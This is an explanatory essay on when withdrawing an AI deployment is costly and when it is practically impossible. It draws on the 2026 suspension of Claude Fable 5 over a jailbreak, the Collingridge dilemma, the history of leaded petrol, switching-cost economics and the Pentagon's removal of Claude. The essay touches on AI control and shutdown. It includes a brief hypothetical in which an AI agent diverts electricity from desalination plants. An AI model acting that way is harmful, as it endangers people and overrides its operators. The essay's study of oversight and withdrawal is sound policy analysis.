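# When withdrawing an AI deployment is costly and when it is practically impossible

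## What counts as withdrawing an AI deployment?

An AI deployment is an AI system in regular use for a particular function, together with the workflows built around it. A bank's fraud-detection deployment, for example, includes the model, the staff who work through its alerts and the procedures that rely on those alerts. Withdrawal means ending that use. Organisations do this for ordinary reasons, such as a run of bad errors or a supplier retiring the product, and occasionally because a government or court orders it. How hard it is depends mostly on what else could do the work. Withdrawing some deployments is expensive and disruptive. With others, no replacement could take over in time, so an organisation may be unable to switch the system off in practice even though it has every legal right to do so.

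A case from June 2026 shows how quickly an AI deployment can be switched off. On 9 June, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls. An official confirmed to reporters for Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the letter imposing the controls came from the Commerce Department. The worry was a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had found.

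The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the arrival of the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The notice, meaning the time between the decision to withdraw and the moment the system stops, was therefore under five hours, for a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. (Officials had wanted it faster. An Anthropic source told Axios of a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company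 90 minutes.)

Restoring the models took longer than withdrawing them. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Reports differ on how long the interruption lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, and *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) gives 20 days. By the calendar, Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days.

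Users probably managed without much difficulty for those nineteen days, because the models had been out for only three days when they were withdrawn and hardly anyone had had time to rebuild a job around them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a programmer who took up Fable 5 on the Tuesday could go back on the Saturday to whatever they had used before. The cybersecurity partners lost more, since Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and whatever they turned to instead was presumably weaker. The episode is good evidence of how quickly a supplier can stop a model, but almost none of what it is like to do without one. If the same order had applied to a model that hospitals and tax offices had relied on for five years, stopping it might still have taken one evening, but its users would have had much more trouble working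 without it.

### Four ways a withdrawal can end

An imaginary insurance office answers 4,000 customer letters a week. It used to employ 40 clerks, who each answered about 100. Now a language model drafts every reply, and the six remaining clerks check the drafts. Then the model's supplier announces that it is closing the service.

The office might move to a rival's model. This is substitution, in which another AI system takes over the work. Someone has to rewrite the instructions, run a few hundred old letters through the new model and compare the answers. That would probably take about two weeks and require paying a consultant.

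The office might instead return the work to clerks. This is reversion, in which people or non-AI tools take over. Six clerks working at the old pace answer 600 letters a week, so 3,400 go unanswered each week until the office can hire, train and find desks for 34 more people. Withdrawing the same AI system from the same office was easy in the previous case and is very hard in this one, so the difficulty depends on what would take the system's place.

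The other two outcomes involve doing less. The first is a reduced service, which is smaller, slower or worse than before. For example, the six clerks answer the complaints that carry a legal deadline, and the other complaints wait. The second is to give up the function, so the office stops answering letters. That can be the sensible choice, since some functions exist only because an AI system made them cheap to run, and few people would miss them.

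Real withdrawals combine these categories. Fable 5 came back as a slightly reduced service with small substitutions. When its new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

Substitution is usually the cheapest of the four, but it leaves the organisation just as dependent on AI. Whether that matters depends on why the organisation is withdrawing the deployment. If one supplier has raised its prices or gone bankrupt, another supplier's model solves the problem. If the problem is a fault that many models share, or a court has ruled that a person must make the decision, a second model doesn't help, and an organisation that has planned only for substitution is unprepared. Shared faults are a realistic possibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki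 and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis of catastrophic AI risk, notes that deployments which share models, data or infrastructure may also share vulnerabilities.

An organisation that withdraws an AI system would need a fallback, which is a staffed, equipped and practised way of doing the work without it. In the insurance office, the fallback is six clerks and whatever they remember of the work. Practice is the easiest of the three requirements to neglect, because a written procedure seems adequate until somebody tries to follow it.

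An office that wants to withdraw an AI deployment may face a switching cost or a missing capability. A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to another existing way of doing the work, such as the consultant's invoice, or hiring and training 34 clerks if the local labour market has them. A missing capability means the office has no working alternative to move to today, however much it is willing to pay.

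Dependence on the system also comes in two forms. Under scale dependence, people still know how to do the work but are too few or too slow for its present volume. The six clerks can write good letters, but not 4,000 a week. Under skill dependence, too few people can still do the work to the required standard without the AI system. If all six clerks joined after the model was introduced and have only ever corrected its drafts, they may not know where to start when given a disputed water-damage claim and the policy wording. An office can have both kinds of dependence at once. Adding staff helps only with scale dependence, unless someone is left who can teach them.

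People say "we can't go back" about at least three different situations. The office may not want to pay thirty-four salaries. It may have the money but need four months to recruit staff, when the law gives it eight weeks to answer a complaint. Or there may be nobody to recruit, because no one can do the job unaided any more. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

### Who decides and who has to manage without

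The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may decide to withdraw it, as the Pentagon did when it began removing Claude. The supplier may also withdraw the product, or a regulator or court may forbid its use.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives a rough count of what stopped AI systems involved in reported harm. He took 1,213 incidents from a public database and had two language models from rival laboratories code each one under a protocol fixed in advance. Nothing had stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80 percent. Of the other 241, private organisations withdrew the system themselves in 76, agencies or other executive bodies ordered the stop in 58, and courts ordered it in 41. Providers and infrastructure operators cut the system off in 34, and a technical stop built into the system halted it in only 32. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline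 within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

These figures cover reported harms, so they are a poor guide to how often each kind of decision-maker ends a deployment. A firm that quietly drops a disappointing tool never enters the database, and Perez's rules exclude withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The figures do show the variety of ways a deployment can be stopped. Most stops came from an institution using its authority, and the built-in off switch was the rarest of the five.

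The power to stop a system is often split as well. Perez explains that under the EU AI Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system may interrupt it, and the deployer must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. The provider, the company that put the system on the market, must take corrective action, up to a recall, and a public authority may step in if that action falls short. A deployer's suspension stops only its own use of the system, while a provider's recall stops it for every customer, including those for whom it was working well.

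In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided on withdrawal for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so Americans lost access too. Customers had no part in the decision. This is common. Many of the people who depend on a deployment, including the staff who work with it and the patients, claimants or passengers they serve, have no say in its withdrawal and get no warning. The decision-maker may not know what these people would fall back on. Anthropic could see that its other models were still running, but it could hardly have known which of its customers had a person who could do the work.

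Lawmakers have paid far more attention to the power to shut down an AI system than to the ability to operate without it. Perez found that the continuity rules for US health data, power grids and banks provide for emergencies and recovery, but that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the public a defined minimum service without AI, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. By Perez's count, only one other proposal considers the harm a shutdown could cause.

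Perez coded 1,213 incidents for whether a stop had been feasible, and none fell into the category "not feasible even in principle". The coding covered only whether somebody could have halted the system, by a switch or a legal power that existed or could have existed. It did not cover how users would have coped afterwards, so the result does not show that withdrawal is always possible. In a hypothetical example, Perez describes an AI agent that allocates electricity and diverts it from a country's desalination plants. Operators stop the agent, but the plants stay down for days while the population has no other source of drinking water.

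### Why it matters whether leaving is costly or impossible

When withdrawal is costly but possible, the operator can still choose it. The insurance office can weigh the cost of 34 clerks against the harm from the model's errors. It may well decide to keep the model, but a worse error or a larger fine could change that decision. Outsiders can also change it by paying part of the cost or giving the office more time to withdraw.

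Withdrawal is practically impossible when a given actor cannot ensure a minimum service without the system, given the time, resources and authority it has. A larger fine does not help in that case, because it does not supply trained clerks. The contract still has its termination clause, and the director can still sign the order. Sienicki and Sienicki write about much larger stakes than office correspondence, up to human extinction, but their short passage on dependence describes this situation. They argue that an organisation may keep both legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They would ask whether the delegation can be reversed in practice, and would give little weight to a "nominal right to withdraw it".

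Their paper is conceptual. It includes no measurements and no case of an organisation in this position, and its formula for the capacity to intervene is a list of six factors without weights. The list is still useful because it separates authority to intervene, the ability to isolate the system, dependence on it and independent fallback capacity. An audit that checked only the first two could pass an organisation that could not cope for more than a few days without the system. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think organisations inevitably end up in this position, because fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can all make interruption less disruptive.

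A regulator can mistake a costly withdrawal for an impossible one, or an impossible one for a costly one. A manager who doesn't want to pay for 34 clerks has a strong incentive to say that reverting is impossible, and a regulator who believes this will leave a bad system running just to save on wages. A regulator who has read only the contract may treat a withdrawal as merely expensive when it would leave patients with no service.

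## Why are technologies hardest to change once their effects are known?

A regulator could try to avoid both mistakes by acting before anybody depends on a system, but there is usually little evidence of harm at that stage. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use (the information problem), and by then people have arranged so much else around it that it is hard to change (the power problem).

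Collingridge wrote that once the need for change is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes another passage, in which he says control has become "costly and slow". Both phrases describe a change that is still possible, given enough money and time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, restates the dilemma more strongly, with change becoming "exceedingly costly or even impossible", although it adds that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Some late changes may well be impossible, but showing that requires separate evidence about what alternatives are left.

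### How lead became part of petrol

A technology becomes entrenched as other things are built around it, which makes it harder to change. Collingridge developed this idea in a 1979 paper and again in the book, using the example of the lead that oil companies added to petrol. A doctoral thesis he supervised, McEvoy's *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), covers the engineering.

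Lead was added to petrol to prevent "knock". In a petrol engine, a spark lights the mixture of fuel and air, and a flame spreads through it. Knock happens when the mixture furthest from the spark detonates before the flame arrives, which wastes power and can wreck the engine. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. In the early 1920s, researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead raised the octane number cheaply, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. They knew of other additives, but according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, they believed that lead would make them more money.

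Engine designers then used the better fuel to raise compression ratios. An engine that compresses its mixture more gets more work out of each litre of fuel, but it also knocks more readily. By McEvoy's figures, raising the compression ratio from 7 to 9.5 improved efficiency by about 10 percent and required fuel about 10 octane numbers higher. Higher compression therefore created demand for still better fuel. By the 1970s, refineries in normal operation produced premium petrol of 93 to 95 octane, but most European cars needed about 99, and lead made up the difference.

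Refineries had adjusted too. They could make 99-octane petrol without lead, but only by using more crude oil and energy, and some lacked the equipment. Lead also let them correct a low-octane batch without changing anything else in the plant.

Cars came to need lead for a second reason, which had nothing to do with knock. It protected the cast-iron seats on which the engine's valves close, and without it the valves could wear through them. A manufacturer could fit tougher seats in new cars at modest cost. For the cars already on the road, the same change meant a major service. (Protecting the valves took only about a third of the lead that the rules then allowed, so a large cut was possible well before a complete ban.)

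The law also adjusted to leaded petrol. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a 1978 European directive that capped lead in petrol at 0.4 grams per litre and barred member states from setting a limit below 0.15. A government that wanted to require lead-free petrol first had to get European law changed.

Removing lead therefore meant changing engines, refineries and regulations together. This was still a switching cost in the sense used earlier, because the fuel could be made another way. McEvoy points out that the reason for using lead had changed. In 1923, engines knocked because refineries could not make good enough petrol. By 1979, refining technology could supply every current engine without lead, and lead was still used because it was cheaper.

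McEvoy also warned that simply turning off the lead at the refinery could have "catastrophic consequences" for road transport. The country could afford to remove lead over ten years, replacing its cars and refitting its refineries along the way. Removing it at a week's notice might have been unmanageable, because there would not have been enough suitable fuel for the millions of vehicles already in use.

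### How the lead came out

The removal of lead from petrol began with the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gases. In 1970, General Motors announced that it would fit converters to meet the new US Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to make an unleaded grade generally available by July 1974. In December 1973 it also ordered a gradual cut in the lead content of all petrol, this time on health grounds. The lead manufacturers sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976. Lead use in American petrol fell by half between 1976 and 1980, and the phase-out was complete in 1995, about 22 years after the EPA ordered the cut.

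Germany acted earlier, cutting the limit on lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. European trade rules prevented it from banning leaded petrol outright, so from 1984 it taxed unleaded petrol less. By 1995 unleaded had over 80 percent of the German market, but still under 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal. Nearly every country had phased out leaded petrol by 2012.

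None of these governments had to convert everything at once. Filling stations sold both fuels while old cars wore out, and each new car with a converter added to the demand for unleaded petrol. Their makers now had their own reason to want lead gone, and entrenchment began to favour unleaded petrol instead of leaded.

Removing lead from gasoline cost much less than opponents had predicted. A full-page newspaper advertisement in 1973 likened it to pouring away a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA's estimate was 30,000. A study of Germany in Needleman and Gee's chapter found that the cost to the economy seems to have been insignificant and that vested interests had biased the forecasts. McEvoy had faced the same difficulty, since most of the available cost data came from lead manufacturers and refiners. AI regulators may face it too, because the operator of a system probably has the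 best figures on what withdrawal would cost.

Leaded petrol illustrates the power problem better than the information problem, because experts foresaw the harm. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then studied 252 people for about seven months, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never continued it, and for the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies. Much of the ignorance came from a lack of independent research, which a longer trial period alone would not have fixed.

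### Choosing things that are easy to correct

Collingridge expected people to make mistakes about technology however carefully they forecast, so he wanted decision-makers to prefer options that they could correct cheaply if they turned out to be wrong. He called the cost of applying the remedy the "control cost". It also helps if the error comes to light quickly and does little damage in the meantime. Where nobody can estimate the control cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off. Keeping several technical options open also makes mistakes easier to correct, but many small units lose the economies of scale of one large one.

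In *The Management of Scale* (1992), David Collingridge applied this argument to projects such as nuclear power, the US space shuttle, high-rise housing and large irrigation schemes. Genus and Stirling list the signs of inflexibility he found in them: large units, high capital intensity, long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Such a technology may be cheap to run if the original decision was right, but correcting a wrong decision is slow and costly.

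AI applications do well on this test. The letter-drafting tool in the imaginary insurance office is a small unit, because one office can drop it without affecting any other. The office pays for what it uses and has sunk little capital. Moving to a rival model would take about two weeks. The tool needs little specialised infrastructure of its own, since suppliers have fairly similar interfaces for sending text to a model and receiving an answer.

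Data centres do badly on all four. A large one costs billions of dollars, takes years to plan and build, and needs specialised chips, cooling and a heavy power supply. The models that run in them fall in between. Training a leading model is expensive and takes months, but the result is software, which its owner can replace without demolishing anything. Unit size is a problem for models, though. In June 2026, Anthropic could not cut off any users from Fable 5 without cutting off all of them.

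A deployment can be easy to withdraw even when the data centre running it is inflexible. The same building can run a different model, so a hospital that drops a diagnostic tool wastes very little of the investment in the data centre. But the owner still needs to keep expensive chips busy. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which suppliers fear a shortage and build generously, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then seems to justify the extra capacity. Something similar could happen with computing power. Low prices and sales pressure would then make it harder to argue for keeping clerks.

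The insurance office easily passes Collingridge's test, yet it would need 34 more clerks to go back to answering letters by hand. His criteria measure how hard it is to get rid of the new technology, but not whether the old way of working still exists. They also omit loss of skill, which is understandable because he drew them from reactors and tower blocks, where the obstacles to changing course are mostly debt and the structures already built.

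Even with leaded petrol, people forgot some of what they had known about the alternatives. In 1921, Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind tetraethyl lead, drove a car to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30 percent alcohol and praised the fuel. By the 1960s, histories of the oil industry no longer mentioned such alternatives, and when Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had studied it before. Reed could repeat the chemistry, but a claims clerk's judgement is harder to recover from a report, and finding out whether people can relearn it requires evidence about people.

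Two related ideas come closer to covering the loss of the old way of doing things. The historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" to describe how large technical systems keep growing in the direction set at their start. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of American cities where car-based suburbs and dismantled bus and trolley lines have made a return to public transport impractical. Gregory Unruh's "carbon lock-in" applies similar reasoning to fossil-fuel energy. Foxon (2002) argues in *Technological and institutional 'lock-in' as a barrier to sustainable innovation* that institutions as well as machines stand in the way of alternatives to fossil fuels.

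### Objections to the dilemma

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, these are that a technology has an early stage and a late one, that people know little about it in the early stage and much more in the late one, and that somebody can steer it early on but has lost that power by the late stage. Liebert and Schmidt question all three for present-day science and technology, and they point out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways of keeping technology controllable.

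The assumption about time looks particularly doubtful for AI. A reactor's design is largely fixed once it is built, but a supplier can alter a deployed model at short notice, as Anthropic did when it put Fable 5 back on the market with a new classifier. So a deployment that is years old and deeply entrenched in its users' work may be running on a model that nobody has studied for more than a few weeks. Its users can then have both of Collingridge's problems at once, because they know little about the system and can no longer easily do without it. Frequent updates also let a supplier repair many faults without anyone having to withdraw the system.

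Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic to Collingridge. Their main complaint is about readers who cite his dilemma and ignore the rest of his work, including his warnings about competition and dogmatism. He warned that rival firms or states may put all their effort into improving one technology and stop looking at others, and that experts whose careers depend on it may shield it from criticism. But Genus and Stirling also find gaps in his work. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they would prevail against powerful companies. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which call for large and urgent ones.

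British lead policy shows how much that first gap matters. In 1981, the transport and energy ministries and the Treasury won an argument within government over lead-free petrol against the health and environment ministries. A well-funded public campaign followed. In April 1983, with an election close, a Royal Commission recommended that all new cars should run on lead-free petrol as soon as practicable, and the government accepted within half an hour of publication. Refineries had hardly changed in those two years, but refusing had become more politically damaging, which a list of engineering marks would not have predicted.

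### Does AI make the dilemma worse?

Several writers think AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen points to AI's fast development cycles, its opacity, its spread across many sectors at once and the way its failures can cascade. Shen adds that states competing for advantage worsen the dilemma through their own policies, for instance by invoking national security so broadly that they learn less from each other's regulation. This is close to Collingridge's worry about competition. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) assumes that the frictions between what AI can do and its use in society are collapsing. Once decisions take little effort to generate, the paper argues, institutions have strong incentives to route more of them through AI. However, this argument is a theoretical model, and whether the frictions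 are in fact collapsing is an empirical question.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If they are right, AI should become entrenched more slowly than the release of new models suggests, leaving more time to correct course.

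Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* uses the Fable 5 shutdown to argue that AI's capability is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern and absorb it. That gap is alarming for anyone trying to write rules, but an institution that has not absorbed a system can still give it up fairly easily, as Fable 5's users could after three days. Dependence develops when institutions reorganize their work around a model. Hundreds of millions of people can gain access to a model in an afternoon, but rebuilding a claims department around it takes much longer.

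Slow organisational change is only partly reassuring, though, because reverting is also an organisational change. There is little reason to expect a firm that took five years to reorganise around a model to undo that in one. Dependence can also develop without a reorganisation. A clerk who starts pasting difficult letters into a chatbot has changed how the work gets done without a manager deciding on it.

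The extra time is also of little use unless somebody uses it to look for harm. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and had at least 70 percent of the American market by 1937. That is slow compared with software, but there was almost no independent research in the United States during those years. Some kinds of harm from AI are easier to detect early. An office can compare a model's letters with the clerks' own and find its mistakes within days, a far quicker test than anyone had for lead in children's blood. The effect on the clerks may take years to appear, and checking letters will not reveal it, because the letters will still be good for as long as the model is running.

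## When is leaving an AI system expensive but possible?

An organisation that finds a fault in its AI system, or a better system elsewhere, has to work out what leaving would cost. Economists have studied these costs for decades, mostly in banking, airlines and office software. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to any investment that a customer makes for one seller and would have to repeat for another. Someone who changes banks has to close one account and open another, someone who changes software has to learn the new program, and a frequent flyer who changes airlines gives up progress towards a free ticket.

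Large switching costs lock a customer in after the first purchase, but "lock-in is seldom absolute", as Farrell and Klemperer (2006) note in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*. A locked-in customer can still leave by paying the cost. Research on switching costs mostly assumes that another seller exists, so it is a good guide to withdrawals that are expensive but possible, and a poor one when no alternatives remain.

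### What an organisation pays to switch

If the imaginary insurance office moves its letter-drafting to a rival's model, installing the new model may be the easy part. In 2026 the US Defense Department ordered Anthropic's Claude off its classified networks, where the defence software company Palantir hosted it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that a source close to Palantir described swapping one model for another as simple. Most of the work was in what people had built around the old model.

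Engineers do some of that work, rebuilding and testing the connections that the office's software uses to send each letter to the model, receive a draft and file it. Staff also have to recheck the prompts, which they wrote by trial and error for one model, because another may respond differently to the same wording. The problem is worse for workflows that chain many prompts together, because a small change in one answer can disrupt every later step.

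Data can also be hard to move. The office may have years of corrected drafts in the old supplier's format. The supplier may also have adjusted a version of the model using the office's letters and refuse to hand it over.

After a switch, people have to learn how the new model behaves. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of a change. Experienced users know which of the old model's answers to double-check, and they may keep looking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones. This relearning doesn't appear on any invoice, and it is probably hardest for the people who were best at using the old model.

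Organisations that handle sensitive material must also get the replacement approved. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months on Pentagon networks. Contracts may also impose penalties, such as a fee for ending a subscription early, although European law limits some of these charges.

Suppliers can raise switching costs on purpose. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit. An AI company could do much the same with tools for building agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of steps on their own. The tools could be convenient but work only with the company's own models.

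### When leaving pays for itself

A sunk cost is money that an organisation has already spent and cannot recover, and it should not affect the decision. If the office paid two million to integrate its present model, it cannot recover that money by leaving. The cost of integrating the next model does count, because the office pays it only if it leaves. People easily confuse these two costs because both are for integration work. A termination fee also counts, but subscription fees that the office owes until December in any case do not.

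The basic rule compares a yearly loss with a one-off cost. Let *C* be the exit cost, *L* the yearly net loss from keeping the system, and *r* the discount rate, which is roughly the yearly return that the organisation could earn on its money elsewhere. A loss of *L* every year, without end, is equivalent to losing *L* / *r* today. The organisation should therefore leave if

*L* / *r* > *C*.

Suppose an operator has an exit cost of 30 million and a discount rate of 10 percent. A yearly loss of 3 million has a present value of 3 / 0.10 = 30 million, the same as the exit cost, so any yearly loss above 3 million justifies leaving. At 4 million a year, staying costs the equivalent of 40 million today, 10 million more than leaving. Delaying the exit for a year saves 3 million in interest on the exit cost, so delay makes sense only if the system loses less than that during the year.

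The net loss from keeping a system is measured against the best alternative, so when the alternative is people, their wages are already included. Suppose the office's model costs 2.5 million a year in fees, errors and complaints, and the 34 extra clerks would cost 1.7 million a year in wages. The net loss from keeping the model is 0.8 million a year, which at 10 percent would justify spending up to 8 million on recruitment, training and desks. A manager who also adds the wages to the exit cost counts them twice and greatly overestimates the cost of going back.

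Two assumptions in the rule need checking. The first is that the losses would go on indefinitely. If the operator in the first example planned to close the whole function after three years, it would need to be losing about 12 million a year, not 3 million, to justify spending 30 million on leaving now. The second is that only the costs to whoever applies the rule matter. A claimant who gets a wrong answer from the insurance office bears a loss that the office may never have to cover.

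A supplier can do this arithmetic too. If leaving would cost its customer 30 million, the supplier can charge almost 3 million a year more than an equally good rival before the customer gains anything by switching. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing, with low prices to attract customers and high ones once they depend on the product. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharging. Klemperer thinks customers usually do worse than that, though he says there is little convincing empirical evidence. A low introductory price for an AI service is weak evidence of what the service will cost in five years. A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the time to fix later prices in the contract.

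### Why organisations stay longer than the rule suggests

Firms often stay in a business well after a simple calculation would favor leaving. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they absorb operating losses for long periods before closing. His 1989 paper on entry and exit showed that this can be rational. When the future is uncertain and leaving is expensive to undo, waiting is valuable because the firm may learn that it never needed to leave.

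Suppose the operator with the 30 million exit cost is now losing 4 million a year and will learn within a year whether the supplier can repair the fault causing the losses. If the repair works, the loss falls permanently to 1 million a year, and if it fails, the loss rises to 7 million. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected loss is still 4 million a year and the basic rule favours leaving now.

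Yet waiting is cheaper. The operator loses 4 million during the year. It then pays 30 million to leave if the repair fails, or stays with future losses worth 10 million if the repair works. Weighting the two outcomes equally, the average cost at the end of the year is 4 + 15 + 5 = 24 million, or about 22 million in today's money, against 30 million for leaving at once. With the same uncertainty of 3 million in either direction, the current loss would have to exceed 5.5 million a year, nearly double the original threshold, for leaving at once to be cheaper.

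Uncertainty also makes firms delay an investment until it looks clearly profitable, because they may not be able to recover the money. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) lists market research, advertising and new staff as costs of starting, and severance pay as a cost of stopping. The expected profit from a system can be too low for a firm to adopt it but too high for a firm to drop it, so a firm's behaviour in that range depends on whether it already has the system. Economists call this hysteresis. It means that an organisation may be right to keep an AI system that it would not buy today.

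The effect does not always run in that direction. In *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, Weeds (1999) modelled research projects with technically uncertain outcomes and found that a firm may abandon them quickly as their prospects decline, sometimes while it could still expect a profit. An AI pilot that does not yet work reliably resembles these projects more than it resembles an established factory. Firms might therefore drop pilots readily and keep mature deployments for too long, even when the same managers make both decisions.

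Waiting is much less attractive if leaving gets harder over time. In the example above, the exit cost stays at 30 million. If the retirement of experienced staff raised it above 48 million within a year, the operator would do better to leave today. If leaving became impossible after the year, the operator would have to bear whatever loss it turned out to have, and the expected cost of waiting would rise to 40 million, the same as deciding now to stay for ever. An organisation that waits for more information should therefore check whether it will still be able to act on it.

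### When staying is a mistake

A path-dependent outcome depends on earlier choices, and the usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with QWERTY although the rival Dvorak layout was better. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the details of this story in 1990. They also doubted that network effects, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as more people adopt it, matter much in general. Klemperer thinks this doubt is probably a minority view. He adds that, whichever layout is faster, it is hard to see what could have persuaded the typists of the 1800s to wait for a better one.

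Liebowitz and Margolis later distinguished three cases, and the distinction is useful even to people who disagree with them about keyboards. In the first, an early choice settles the outcome but does no harm because the options were equally good. In the second, people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew then, but changing it would now cost more than it is worth. In the third, which is the only one they consider truly inefficient, people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not.

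Most complaints about being stuck with an AI supplier probably describe regret about the original purchase. A hospital might have bought the best available transcription model in 2024 and now wish it had waited for a better one. If switching would cost more than the improvement is worth, the hospital is right to stay. Staying is a mistake only if the gain from switching clearly exceeds the exit cost and the hospital has no good reason to wait for more information. Whether the original purchase was wise doesn't affect this decision. Farrell and Klemperer make the same distinction when discussing QWERTY, separating whether the market chose well at the time from whether switching would be worthwhile now.

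From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is waiting for a good reason or is just reluctant to leave. One way to find out is to ask what it expects to learn, by what date, and which answer would make it leave. "The supplier is testing a repair, and we will leave if it fails in March" is a reason to wait, while "We have put too much into this to stop" is an appeal to sunk costs.

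A group can also get stuck with an AI system without any of its members making a mistake. Farrell and Klemperer describe "collective switching costs", which arise when early users' choices constrain later ones. If every contractor on a project builds its tools around one model, a contractor that switches alone loses compatibility with the rest, even if all would be better off switching together. Someone with authority over the group can solve this by ordering everyone to switch at once.

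### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department gave such an order in 2026, and the removal that followed is unusually well documented. Claude had been deployed on the Pentagon's classified networks in late 2024, before any other large language model publicly known to be there. It mainly turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. Kahn told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Claude also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

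The Defense Department wanted terms that let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports that on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk the same day. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth set aside the six months for moving the services to another provider, so the plan from the start was to replace Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

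War with Iran began the next day, and American forces were using Claude in it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that on 17 March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off its Anthropic tools. Other parts of the military ruled Claude out more quickly. Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* reports that a Marine Corps colonel told them on 20 March that the Corps would follow the department's new guidance.

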